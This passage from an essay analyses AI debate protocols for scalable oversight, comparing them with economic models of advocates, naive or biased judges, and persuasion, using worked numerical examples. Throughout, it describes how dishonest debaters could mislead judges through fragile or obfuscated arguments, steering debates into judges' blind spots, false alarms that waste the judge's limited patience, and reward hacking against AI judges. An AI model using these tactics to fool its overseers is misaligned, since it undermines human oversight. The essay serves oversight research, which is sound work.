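A dishonest B can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. A can then object that 99% is too low for any step, but it gains only 0.01, which may be less than B saved by denying the main claim. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, a limit on sensitivity like the one in the doubly-efficient protocol. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. In the 100-step argument, an error rate of 1% per step can overturn the conclusion every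 time, so *ρ* is 100.

Now suppose A claims that most of 90 studies support a drug, and that 60 of them do. The claim is false only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. To call a true claim of this kind certainly false, B must give the 60 studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. A can then pick a study with at least that chance and gain 0.25 or more at the final check. Here *ρ* is 4. With one round of sub-claims, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/*ρ*², or about 0.06, so B does worse by lying than by conceding.

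The main theorem combines this guarantee with a limit on dishonest provers. An honest A that has a stable argument and can answer all of its sub-questions earns at least a known amount against any B. For any A, there is also a B, with somewhat more computing power, that limits A's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions A gets right. A therefore does best by being right almost all the time. The protocol in effect moves the burden of proof from B to A, so an A with unstable arguments tends to lose even when its answer is correct.

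Several things limit the theorem's practical value. It concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular one. The computing power B needs grows very fast with the number of sub-claims. The bound contains a factor of 64 when A makes two sub-claims at a time and about a billion when A makes ten, so it is useless for a claim split 100 ways at once. Splitting the claim in half seven times avoids that problem, but *ρ* is 2 at each split, which multiplies to 128 over seven splits. The proof constructs B by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable B exists but leaves open whether training would find it. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

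### Sensitivity and random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol. A breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. B then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, in which case A loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random for A to defend in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim, and A wins if it answered correctly.

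The protocol measures sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*. Consider a liar who wants to overturn the conclusion every time by reversing some of the answers, but who varies which ones to avoid reversing any single answer often. If the best the liar can do is to reverse each answer at most one time in four, the fractional block sensitivity is 4. This number equals the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate. B can also use it to choose what to check. If the sensitivity is 4, B can pick sub-claims with probabilities that give at least a one-in-four chance of hitting an error, whichever set of errors A has relied on.

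| A's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | B's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps are true | 1 step | 100 | at least 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 study | 50 | at least 2% |
| 60 of 90 studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 15 studies | 4 | at least 25% |
| The trial data are genuine, and 60 of 90 studies support the claim | the data, or 15 studies | 5 | at least 20% |

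In the last row, B should question the trial data a fifth of the time and otherwise pick one of the 60 studies. If B chose evenly among the 61 sub-claims, it would have less than a 2% chance of exposing false data.

If A's answer to a question is wrong, the protocol catches A with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*, whatever A does, where *ρ* is the sensitivity and *d* is the number of rounds. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average over many. With a sensitivity of 4 and two rounds, the chance is at least one in 16. Running the debate 47 times raises that minimum to 95%, and an honest A with a suitable argument survives every run. By comparison, if each claim splits into 90 sub-claims, checking everything over two rounds would take 8,100 judgements.

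The judge and the debaters must agree in advance on a rule that turns the answers to the sub-claims into a verdict. The protocol assumes that this rule gives the right conclusion whenever the answers are right, and that people can easily see this. A rule that accepts whatever conclusion most correct published papers support will give a false verdict if most of those papers happen to point the wrong way.

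A cleverer protocol could not greatly reduce the number of judgements needed for fragile arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that any method that can use human judgement only by asking people questions must ask on the order of *ρᵈ* questions. For the 100-step argument, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 90 judgements. This bound applies even if B is honest and helps the judge, provided B has no other way to locate the flaw.

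Some of the claims that matter most for safety are fragile. "This program contains no sabotage" is false if even one line contains sabotage. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York laws that gave him more power than their sponsors realised. A claim that none of a law's 200 clauses grants such hidden power has a sensitivity of 200.

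Extra evidence for each step does not make such an argument less sensitive. Suppose A supports each of 100 steps with three tests and needs two of the three to be valid. A liar needs only two invalid tests for the same step, out of 300 in total, and checking one test at random finds an invalid one with probability 1/150. The evidence has to bear on the conclusion as a whole, as the 90 studies do. For mathematical claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

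### Paying for the search

So far, the debaters have known everything they could know from the start. Economists have also studied how to motivate people to look for evidence. The best-known argument for using opposed advocates comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999).

In a simplified version of their model, a council can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and, independently, evidence for lowering it. A search for either kind costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The council will change the limit if it sees evidence for one side only, and leave it alone if it sees both or neither. It can't observe how hard anyone has searched, and it can pay people only according to what it decides.

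Suppose the council hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus if the limit changes. Searching one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because a second piece of evidence would cancel the first. To make the second search worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5, so the council expects to pay at least 6 for searches that cost 2. A bonus for leaving the limit alone would make things worse, since an investigator who did nothing would collect it.

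Suppose the council hires an advocate for each side and pays a bonus to whichever gets its way. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and one who does not search never wins. A bonus of about 4.17 is enough to make both search, and the council expects to pay 2 in total, exactly the cost of the searches. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would give the neutral investigator a reason to make the second search, but the advocates would still search.

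The advantage comes from paying by results. If the council could pay 2.5 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search both sides for an expected total payment of 2. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to payments that depend on the information provided, and finds that hiring people who already favour a side costs less than hiring impartial ones.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1996, working paper; journal version 1998) leaves aside the cost of searching and compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who listens to two interested parties. Shin finds that listening is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. He attributes this to increasing returns, meaning that extra information is worth more to the arbitrator when it goes to a party who is already well informed.

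A small example shows where increasing returns can come from. Suppose that two parties are equally likely to be right and that proof of who is right always exists. An arbitrator who finds the proof half the time and otherwise guesses is correct 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the arbitrator relies on the parties for proof. Party A finds it 80% of the time and party B 20% of the time, which also averages 50%, and each shows it only if it helps their case. The arbitrator rules for whoever shows proof, and for B if nobody does, because A would probably have found any proof in A's favour. The arbitrator is then correct whenever B is right and 80% of the time when A is right, which is 90% overall. If each party found the proof half the time, the arbitrator would be correct 75% of the time, the same as without the parties. In this example, all of the benefit comes from putting the burden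 of proof on the better-informed party.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) let each party gather evidence at a cost and show its most favourable piece, while a neutral investigator reports the average. They find that neither system is always better. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that the adversarial system achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they add that the state may prefer the inquisitorial system because that system lets it control all spending on investigation, whereas opposing parties can investigate only as far as their wealth allows.

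### Two copies of one model

Some of these results carry over to AI debate with assigned sides. A developer pays for the computing either way, so the bonus in Dewatripont and Tirole's model corresponds to the reward that trains a model to search. In the speed-limit example, a second search raises a neutral model's chance of reward by 8 percentage points, while a search raises an advocate's chance by 24 points. Training should therefore teach the advocates to search more readily. This advantage matters less where a developer can reward evidence directly, such as each bug that a test confirms. Unequal wealth is also less of a concern because the developer can give both debaters the same computing budget.

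However, the council could respond to conflicting evidence by leaving the limit alone, and it was right to do so. A judge choosing between two answers in a debate has no such middle option. One answer is wrong, and the developer rewards the debater assigned to it for finding evidence that is true but misleading. Some of the advocates' extra search is therefore for ways to mislead the judge.

In the economic models, the advocates are also separate people, whereas AI debaters are often copies of one AI model. If the two experts who were each right 90% of the time always made the same mistakes, the judge could be only 90% confident when they agreed, not 99%. Shin's argument is also weaker for copies if it depends, as in the example above, on one party being better informed. But the copy that wrote a program may still know more about it than the copy that reviews it. The judge could then put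 the burden of proof on the author, as prover-estimator debate does.

Shared blind spots do the most damage when mistakes are unintentional. Suppose a model could make 100 mistakes in a piece of work, and every copy of it detects the same 60. The copy that does the work corrects those 60, and the copy that reviews it finds none of the remaining 40. A different model that detected 60% of mistakes independently would find about 24 of the 40. A copy may still be the best opponent available against deliberate deception, because it is likely to have whatever information the deceiver has.

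Assigning sides helps with some blind spots. If two copies of a model share a false belief and are free to choose their answers, both will give the same wrong answer and neither will look for evidence against it. If the developer assigns one of them the opposite answer, that copy has a reason to look. This is the strongest support Dewatripont and Tirole's argument gives to assigned-side debate. But assigning sides doesn't help if the model would overlook the evidence however hard it searched.

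Random checks can reach some of that evidence. In the sensitive-debate protocol, B picks a sub-claim at random based on the structure of the argument, so it doesn't have to suspect the sub-claim. If A wrongly claims that 60 of 90 studies support a drug, B has at least a 25% chance of picking a bad study, even if both copies believe every study is sound. Prover-estimator debate offers less protection. Its theorem guarantees that some B has probabilities in which A can find no fault, but a copy that shares A's false confidence may not be that B. A developer could also let B choose its own target half the time and have it pick at random otherwise. With a sensitivity of 4, this keeps at least a 12.5% chance of picking an error that neither copy can see, though the person who judges the sub-claim must still be able to recognise the error.

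## How good the judge must be

Most of the economic models so far assume a judge who reasons perfectly, knows what each expert wants, and starts with correct beliefs about how likely each state of the world is. AI debate is meant for less capable judges. People forget to ask what a speaker left out, start with mistaken beliefs, and lose patience with long arguments. Some of the economic results still hold for such judges, as long as the judges understand each piece of evidence they see.

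### Taking evidence at face value

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. In their model, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. An unsophisticated judge takes each statement literally and doesn't ask why the speaker said no more.

In the example of the machine that an inspector has graded from 1 to 5, a sceptical buyer treats a supplier's silence as a 1. A naive buyer pays the average of the grades that the evidence leaves open. If the supplier has a 3 and proves only that the grade is at least 3, the naive buyer pays 4, which is 1 too much. If a rival who wants a low price has the same report and proves that the grade is at most 3, only a 3 is left, and the buyer pays the right price without thinking about anyone's motives.

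Suppose that whenever the judge would make a wrong decision, at least one speaker prefers the right one and can prove what the state is. That speaker will prove it, so no equilibrium can end in a wrong decision. The judge needs no prior beliefs about the state and doesn't have to know what either speaker wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace sophistication in the judge when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general.

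Two rivals may share an interest in withholding information. Suppose two firms are competing to repair a bridge, and both have an engineer's report showing that it needs no repair. Neither gains if the council cancels the contract, so neither will show the report, and a naive council will pay for the repair.

AI debate usually avoids this problem, because a wrong verdict always makes one debater lose. The exception is a debate in which both answers are wrong and the judge has to choose one. Allowing a draw would help, since a debater who expected to lose would then prefer to prove both answers wrong.

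The requirement for proof is harder to meet. If the supplier could assert without proof that the grade was 5, and the rival could assert that it was 1, a naive buyer would have no way to choose between them. A judge faced with an obfuscated argument has the same problem.

### Selected evidence and biased juries

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, study a jury that starts with biased beliefs and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each litigant has selected what to present. Litigants also have to pay to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi find that the jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

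An example shows how the errors can cancel. Suppose a fifth of the parts a factory delivered are faulty. The customer sues, and the jury will award 1,000 times its estimate of the faulty share. Each side tests parts at random, at a cost of 1 per test, and shows the jury only the parts that help its case. Finding a faulty part takes five tests on average, and finding a good one takes 1.25. The jury uses the share of faulty parts among those it has seen as its estimate.

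If the jury has seen *F* faulty parts and *G* good ones, *N* in total, one more faulty part raises the award by about 1,000*G*/*N*², and one more good part lowers it by about 1,000*F*/*N*². Each side stops when another part would cost as much to find as it would gain:

1,000*G*/*N*² = 5 and 1,000*F*/*N*² = 1.25

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *F*/*G* = 1/4, so the jury's estimate is exactly one fifth. The customer shows 32 faulty parts and the factory shows 128 good ones. The factory shows more because good parts are easier to find when most parts are good.

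If the jury is biased against the factory and begins as if it had already seen 20 faulty parts, the customer shows only 12 and the estimate doesn't change. But if the jury begins as if it had seen 50 faulty parts, the customer has no reason to show any, the factory shows 150 good ones, and the estimate changes to 25%. The result therefore holds only if both sides produce evidence.

Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics may overstate the harm done by jurors' biases and rules of thumb. In this example, though, the errors cancel only because both sides pay the same for a test. If the factory's tests cost twice as much, the jury's estimate rises to one third. Developers can meet this condition of equal costs more easily than courts can. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out that using the same model on both sides may remove differences in skill and access to information.

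Debates usually set the same limit for both sides, which causes a different problem. If each side may show four parts and both do, the jury sees four faulty parts and four good ones and estimates that half are faulty. The jury was right before only because the side with the better case showed more. The argument also depends on the question being about a proportion, so it gives no reason to trust a naive jury when one fatal flaw decides the matter.

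### A judge with limited patience

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey analyse a judge with a similar weakness in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their *feature debate*, the world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer, and then the two take turns revealing up to *N* facts each. Lying about a fact doesn't help a debater, because the judge can check it and penalise the liar. A debater's reward is larger the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief and the further its opponent's answer is from it.

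The judge knows in advance how likely every combination of facts is and updates correctly on each fact revealed. But they treat the facts as if nobody had selected them, and can consider only 2*N* of them.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, either debater can reveal them all, so both do best by answering truthfully. But Kovařík and Carey show that when the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, for some questions the debaters do best with an answer that is as wrong as possible, and for others with one that is off by one half on average.

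Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a used car is reliable and starts with even odds. Three facts favour the car, and each multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 4. A past accident divides them by 8. Nothing else is relevant. Each debater reveals its strongest facts first, and the debater arguing against the car has only irrelevant facts left after mentioning the accident.

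| Facts each debater may reveal | Odds that the car is reliable | Judge's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/8, or 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 16/8, or 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 64/8, or 8 to 1 | 89% |

The full evidence supports 89%, which the judge reaches in the longest debate. Shorter debates favour the critic, whose case rests on one strong point. The error always comes from evidence the debaters have not yet shown. The debaters show their strongest facts first, so the judge can stop early once the trailing side could not catch up even if all its remaining facts were as strong as its last one.

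Other questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its bolts are sound, and the judge thinks each bolt is equally likely to be sound or loose. In fact, all four are sound. Each debater may reveal three facts. A, who argues that the bridge is safe, shows three sound bolts, and B reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge then gives a 50% probability that the bridge is safe. With ten sound bolts and the same limit on facts, that probability would be below 1%.

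The judge goes wrong here by ignoring B's choice of subject. B would have shown a loose bolt if there had been one, so a judge who asked why B was talking about paint would conclude that the bridge was safe. A less sophisticated judge can reach the same conclusion by following a rule that A must claim every bolt is sound and wins unless B shows a loose one. Kovařík and Carey leave such general claims out of their model but consider them an especially promising way to improve it.

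Some debates are unstable. Suppose the question is whether the number of loose bolts is odd, and the judge believes loose bolts are rare. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge assumes it is the last and becomes confident in the opposite answer. If there are many loose bolts, whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by reversing the speaking order. If the judge's final belief is 30% in one order and 70% in the other, any answer in between is optimal for the debaters, so the debate can be wrong by at least 20 percentage points. Passing this test proves little, because in the four-bolt example the order makes no difference and the judge is still off by 50 points.

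A dishonest debater can also waste the judge's patience. B might reveal that a rivet is missing, and A must then use a turn to explain that a weld has replaced it. If A needs every turn to make its own case, B can win by raising enough false alarms. Some alarms take several turns to answer, which makes the tactic more effective.

### When the judge misreads the evidence

So far we have assumed that the judge understands each fact correctly, but human judges also make mistakes about individual facts. Some of these mistakes are random, so another person, or the same person on another day, would probably get the answer right, while others are systematic, and the judge gets the same question wrong every time.

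Repetition works well against random error. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of nine is right 99.9% of the time. This is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. *When Consensus Acquits* treats his 1785 work as the start of the theory of juries. The theorem requires each judge to be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

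Condorcet's jurors consider a question that somebody else has set, but debaters help choose the question their judges consider, so high average accuracy offers little protection. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each judge has a 10% chance of being permanently wrong about any one of them. B is almost certain to find a step that fools a lone judge. With three judges whose blind spots are independent, the chance that some step fools a majority is still 94%. It falls to about 9% with nine judges. With 31, it would be below 1% even if B could steer the debate to any of a million claims.

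These numbers depend heavily on independence. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests panels of language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. If *K* judges each err with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the share who err is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, nine judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and adding more can never reduce it more than two independent judges would. Even this may be too optimistic for a debate. If one claim in a million fools every judge, the correlation can be close to zero, but a debater who finds that claim will win however many judges there are.

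*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris and colleagues predict that majority voting will preserve any error that most jurors share. They also stress that a jury must cope with the worst claim a debater can steer it towards, not just typical claims. Their open questions include whether jurors should deliberate, how much weight to give a juror's confidence, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

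The economic results above don't cover this kind of error. Milgrom and Roberts' naive judge overlooks a speaker's motives but reads the inspector's report correctly. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury starts with the wrong beliefs but can still tell a faulty part from a good one. Both results fail if the judge always mistakes a good part for a faulty one.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

A debate can be designed to work despite some systematic errors by the human judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the judge on a set of questions he chooses, as long as the set contains at most a fraction *ε* of all questions. If the judge is wrong about no more than that fraction, an honest Bob can correct all the mistakes.

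Suppose Alice claims that most of 90 studies support a drug, and *ε* is 5%, so Bob may overrule the judge on up to four studies. If only 44 support the drug but the judge mistakenly counts four more, Alice appears to have a majority, with 48. Bob overrules the four mistakes, and Alice loses. If 60 studies support the drug, a dishonest Bob can remove only four of them, and Alice still wins. She would win even if the judge had also wrongly rejected four others, because 52 would remain.

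Irving shows that, when both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an *ε*-fraction of errors. Fragile arguments fail, as they do in the sensitive-debate protocol. For example, if Alice's argument has 100 steps and needs all of them to be true, Bob can defeat her by overruling the judge on one step.

The harder problem is choosing which questions the fraction is measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debates lead to, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. Too wide a range of questions also gives Bob too much power. If the 5% applied to every question about medical research, Bob could overrule the judge on all 90 studies. Wei Dai, commenting on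 the post, raises a version of this problem in which Bob rejects every answer relevant to the dispute.

Dai also asks how anyone could measure *ε* when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replies that teams of experts could spend more time on some questions. Failing that, developers could raise *ε* until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. He does not think the second option is very good, because it sets *ε* by what the system can tolerate rather than by what is safe.

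No protocol can repair every error of this kind. Debate is a quick way to reach the conclusion that people would reach if they could judge every step of a huge argument. Irving points out in a separate comment that systematic bias can make that conclusion itself wrong. Even perfect debaters would then lead the judge to the wrong answer.

### The biased-market objection

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a summary of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, compares debate to a market. Suppose people expect to enjoy a lollipop three times as much as they will. Competition still brings the price down to the cost of production, but people buy too many lollipops. Similarly, according to the post, stronger debaters will come closer to the most persuasive argument, which may support a falsehood if the judge is biased.

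The theory of zero-sum games supports part of the objection. Good training can bring both debaters close to optimal play, but the value of the game depends on how the judge responds to each argument. If the judge finds a false argument more convincing than every reply, optimal debaters will use it.

The post adds that the truth often takes longer to explain. Correcting a false idea that fits in a sentence may take a short textbook, and a dishonest debater can attack the textbook at any point. One reader replies that judges are right to distrust long arguments, since every extra step is another chance to be wrong. That is a reasonable rule when the judge knows nothing else about an argument, but it penalises the honest side whenever the true explanation is long. Protocols that narrow a dispute to one step work better, because the honest side only has to defend that step.

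Another reader argues that every method of forming beliefs depends on its starting assumptions, so the objection is not specific to debate. This is true, but a judge working alone doesn't face two systems that have trained for thousands of rounds to find the judge's mistakes. A third reader suggests that people should reject proposals too complex for them to understand and keep asking for simpler ones. That would reduce the risk, but people would also reject some correct answers.

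Every lollipop seller gains when buyers overrate lollipops, so no seller has a reason to correct them. But in a debate, a mistake that helps one side hurts the other, so the other side has a reason to correct it. Suppose debater A reports that a medical test is 90% accurate and that a patient has tested positive, and the judge concludes that the patient is probably ill. If the disease affects one person in 1,000, debater B can explain that about 100 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does. A judge who understands the explanation will change their mind, and A will gain nothing from the judge's mistake.

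Milgrom and Roberts' argument applies when the judge's bias can be corrected, because the losing side has the motive and the means to correct it. The argument fails when a bias survives the best correction anyone could offer. Debate therefore needs a judge who can be corrected, even if they begin with many biases. For every false argument, there is a reply that such a judge finds more convincing. This is similar to Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

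Early experiments suggest that opponents help, though perhaps not only by correcting the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained against an AI judge learns to fool it, and that adding an opponent reduces this. But in the image game of *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, debate before a judge that did not learn was barely better than averaging that judge's verdicts over random selections of evidence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from averaging out errors that a single speaker would exploit.

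### A judge who cannot follow the argument

A judge with no particular bias may still be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose a judge accepts the best argument for a true claim 70% of the time and the best argument for a false claim 60% of the time. If true and false claims are equally common, the judge is right 55% of the time.

Because judges accept the two kinds of argument at different rates, adding more judges can help. A simple majority of 1,000 independent judges would accept nearly everything, but if developers accept a claim only when more than 65% of the judges do, they will be right over 99.9% of the time. If the judges accepted both kinds of argument 60% of the time, no number of judges and no threshold would help.

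A proof counts as hard evidence only if the judge responds to it differently from an imitation. If the judge can't tell the two apart, the value argument for cheap talk applies, even if one debater has a perfect proof. This is why Milgrom and Roberts' result, which allows for a very naive judge, doesn't allow for one who cannot read the evidence.

Narrowing the dispute to one step helps only if the judge can check that step and see why the conclusion depends on it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debates about code and logic improved on the alternatives only when the judge was capable enough. Some judges below that threshold did not engage with the critic's reasoning.

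Developers could look for the gap in advance by showing the judge valid and invalid arguments about questions whose answers they already know. The invalid arguments would have to come from debaters trained to persuade that judge, because an ordinary invalid argument might fool the judge 20% of the time, while the most persuasive one, which a trained debater would use, might fool it 70% of the time.

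## Equilibrium, commitment and hidden aims

Papers on expert advice and papers on AI debate both study when speakers will tell the truth, but they often prove different things. An economist may show only that honest reports can form an equilibrium, while a developer needs the debaters to be honest in whichever equilibrium training leads to. The results also differ in whether the judge, the experts or nobody has to keep a promise. Almost all assume that the speakers care only about the payoffs in the model.

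### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest guarantee is that some equilibrium reveals the truth. The minister who consults a spender and a saver can learn the right share of the budget exactly if both experts expect a harsh response to conflicting reports. But the same game also has a babbling equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which of the two the players will reach. The truthful equilibrium also depends on what the minister would believe if the reports conflicted, which never happens in that equilibrium.

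A stronger guarantee covers every equilibrium, as Milgrom and Roberts' result about the naive buyer, the supplier and the rival does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets the same standard for AI debate, where a protocol succeeds if debater A answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Zero-sum debates with an announced verdict rule have an advantage because each debater's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. If the developer assigns the sides, the judge's accuracy is also the same in every equilibrium.

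One way to prove such a result is to show that, for every dishonest strategy A could choose, B has a reply that leaves A worse off than honesty would. The proof of the theorem about prover-estimator debate uses this method. B's reply may depend on A's whole strategy, so the theorem uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying.

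The strongest guarantee is that honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* claims this for both debaters in its protocol. The claim holds for A, because an honest A with a suitable argument wins every time, but it is slightly too strong for B. B is supposed to pick sub-claims at random, but if A always lied about the same study, B would do better to pick that study every time. Repetition keeps this advantage small. In the earlier example with 47 runs, random picking exposes a false answer at least 95% of the time, so no other strategy can beat it by more than five percentage points.

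A small game shows why having a winning reply to every lie is a weaker condition than dominance. Suppose A's argument has two steps, A can lie in one of them, and B can check one. The entries are A's rewards, which B wants to minimize.

| | B checks step 1 | B checks step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **A lies in step 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **A lies in step 2** | 1 | 0 |

B can defeat either lie by checking the right step. If B tosses a coin to choose the step, both lies earn A only 0.5 on average, and A is honest in every equilibrium. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because A would earn more by lying in step 2 if B always checked step 1.

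### What training can reach

Suppose developers train these two debaters by letting each switch to its best reply to the other's latest strategy. B checks step 1, so A lies in step 2. B then switches to checking step 2, so A lies in step 1. This cycle repeats forever, so A is never honest during training, even though it is honest in every equilibrium.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play in a finite zero-sum game approaches equilibrium if each player makes the best reply to the opponent's whole record instead of the latest move. In this game, B's record would approach a mix of checks under which A gains nothing by lying. Developers can imitate this by training each debater against many earlier versions of the other. But Robinson's theorem assumes exact best replies in a game with a complete table of strategies, whereas training a language model makes small changes that may never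 reach one.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate also requires training to come very close to equilibrium. Suppose the arguments have a sensitivity of 4 and there is one round of sub-claims. The theorem then guarantees that A is right on more than 95% of questions only if each debater's average payoff is within 0.000625 of the best it could achieve, on a scale where a single human judgement can change the payoff by as much as 1. A must also be able to answer all the sub-questions for 99.94% of questions, and its arguments must be stable for the same percentage.

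*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that developers can tell from A's average reward whether training has worked, but this is true only if B is close to its best reply to A. If B is poorly trained, A might receive just as much reward for false answers. Developers could check B by freezing A and training several new versions of B against it. If A's reward fell sharply, the original average would be weak evidence that training had worked.

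*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training is much more stable when honesty is dominant, but reports no training experiment. The argument is plausible because A's best strategy stays the same as B changes. But if B never picked a false sub-claim, lying would win as often as honesty, and training would favour neither. Developers may be able to avoid this by using an ordinary program instead of training B. B's picks depend only on the structure of A's argument, so a program could make them where that structure is simple. The program might have only a small chance of exposing a false answer, but that chance would give A a dependable reason to be honest.

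### Holding the judge to a rule

If the judge announces a verdict rule and keeps to it, the debaters need to know only what the judge will do after each transcript. The judge's beliefs after something unexpected don't matter. But the judge may later want to break the rule.

Suppose A submits reports, and a judge needs an hour to check each one. A gains 1 from a lie that the judge misses and loses 4 from one that the judge catches. If the judge announces a rule of checking slightly more than one report in five and sticks to it, lying doesn't pay, so A is always honest and the judge spends about 0.2 hours per report. But if A is always honest, checking wastes time. A judge who decided afresh each time would stop checking, and A would start to lie. If the judge loses ten hours from each missed lie, then in the only equilibrium A lies 10% of the time and the judge checks 20% of the time. Between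 checking and missed lies, the judge loses an average of one hour per report, about five times as much as under the announced rule.

Debate protocols create similar temptations. In the sensitive-debate protocol, A loses immediately if its conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Suppose A relies on 50 of 99 studies but has nearly always been right. The judge will probably want to accept the conclusion. But if the judge did so regularly, A would have no reason to look for an argument less sensitive to errors, and a dishonest A could rely on sensitive ones. Similarly, the judge in Vaccari's game is tempted to follow the milder report.

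A judge who is free to decide after listening becomes a third player in the game. Even if the debaters' interests are exactly opposed, this game may have several equilibria with different levels of accuracy, including a babbling equilibrium when the debaters have only cheap talk. Commitment matters less when the evidence is conclusive. For example, a buyer who sees an inspector's grade will willingly pay the price it justifies, without having committed to do so beforehand.

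A program can follow a fixed rule exactly, and a human judge can follow written instructions fairly closely. Developers may have good reason to keep retraining an AI judge on its past mistakes, but doing so weakens its commitment to a fixed rule. The debaters then face a changing rule, and the theorems about fixed rules no longer apply directly. Commitment also doesn't help the judge when the debate is pure cheap talk, because the value argument holds for any announced rule.

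### Experts who commit to a test

In another family of economic models, called *Bayesian persuasion*, the experts make the commitment. Each expert chooses a test before knowing the state, and the judge sees both the test's design and its result. The expert may choose a vague or slanted test, but cannot change or hide the result.

Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and a regulator will approve it if the evidence raises this to at least 60%. The maker wants approval whether or not the drug works. A perfectly accurate trial would lead to approval 30% of the time. The maker does better with a trial that the drug always passes if it works and passes two times in seven if it doesn't. The drug then passes half the time, and a pass raises the chance that it works to 60%, so the regulator approves it whenever it passes.

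Now suppose that a rival who wants the drug rejected runs an independent trial at the same time. The rival can choose a trial that has a 1% chance of proving that a working drug works and otherwise shows nothing. If a drug passes the maker's trial and the rival's trial shows nothing, the chance that the drug works falls from 60% to 59.8%, and the regulator rejects it. The approval rate drops to 0.3%. The maker would have done better to run an accurate trial, which guarantees a 30% approval rate.

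The rival cannot leave any doubt either. Suppose the rival's worst result, short of proof that the drug is useless, divides the odds that it works by ten. The maker can then choose a trial that every working drug passes but only one in 35 useless drugs passes. If a drug passes, the odds that it works are 15 to 1. Even after the rival's worst inconclusive result, they are 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance, so the regulator approves. The maker gets approval for every working drug and some useless ones, more than 30% in total. The rival can prevent this only by running an accurate trial.

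In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove that this holds generally. With two possible states, zero-sum experts reveal the truth in every equilibrium unless they are indifferent to all information. With more states and a finite number of possible decisions, the judge almost always learns enough to make the right decision. If the experts' payoffs are only nearly zero-sum, every equilibrium typically comes close to full revelation.

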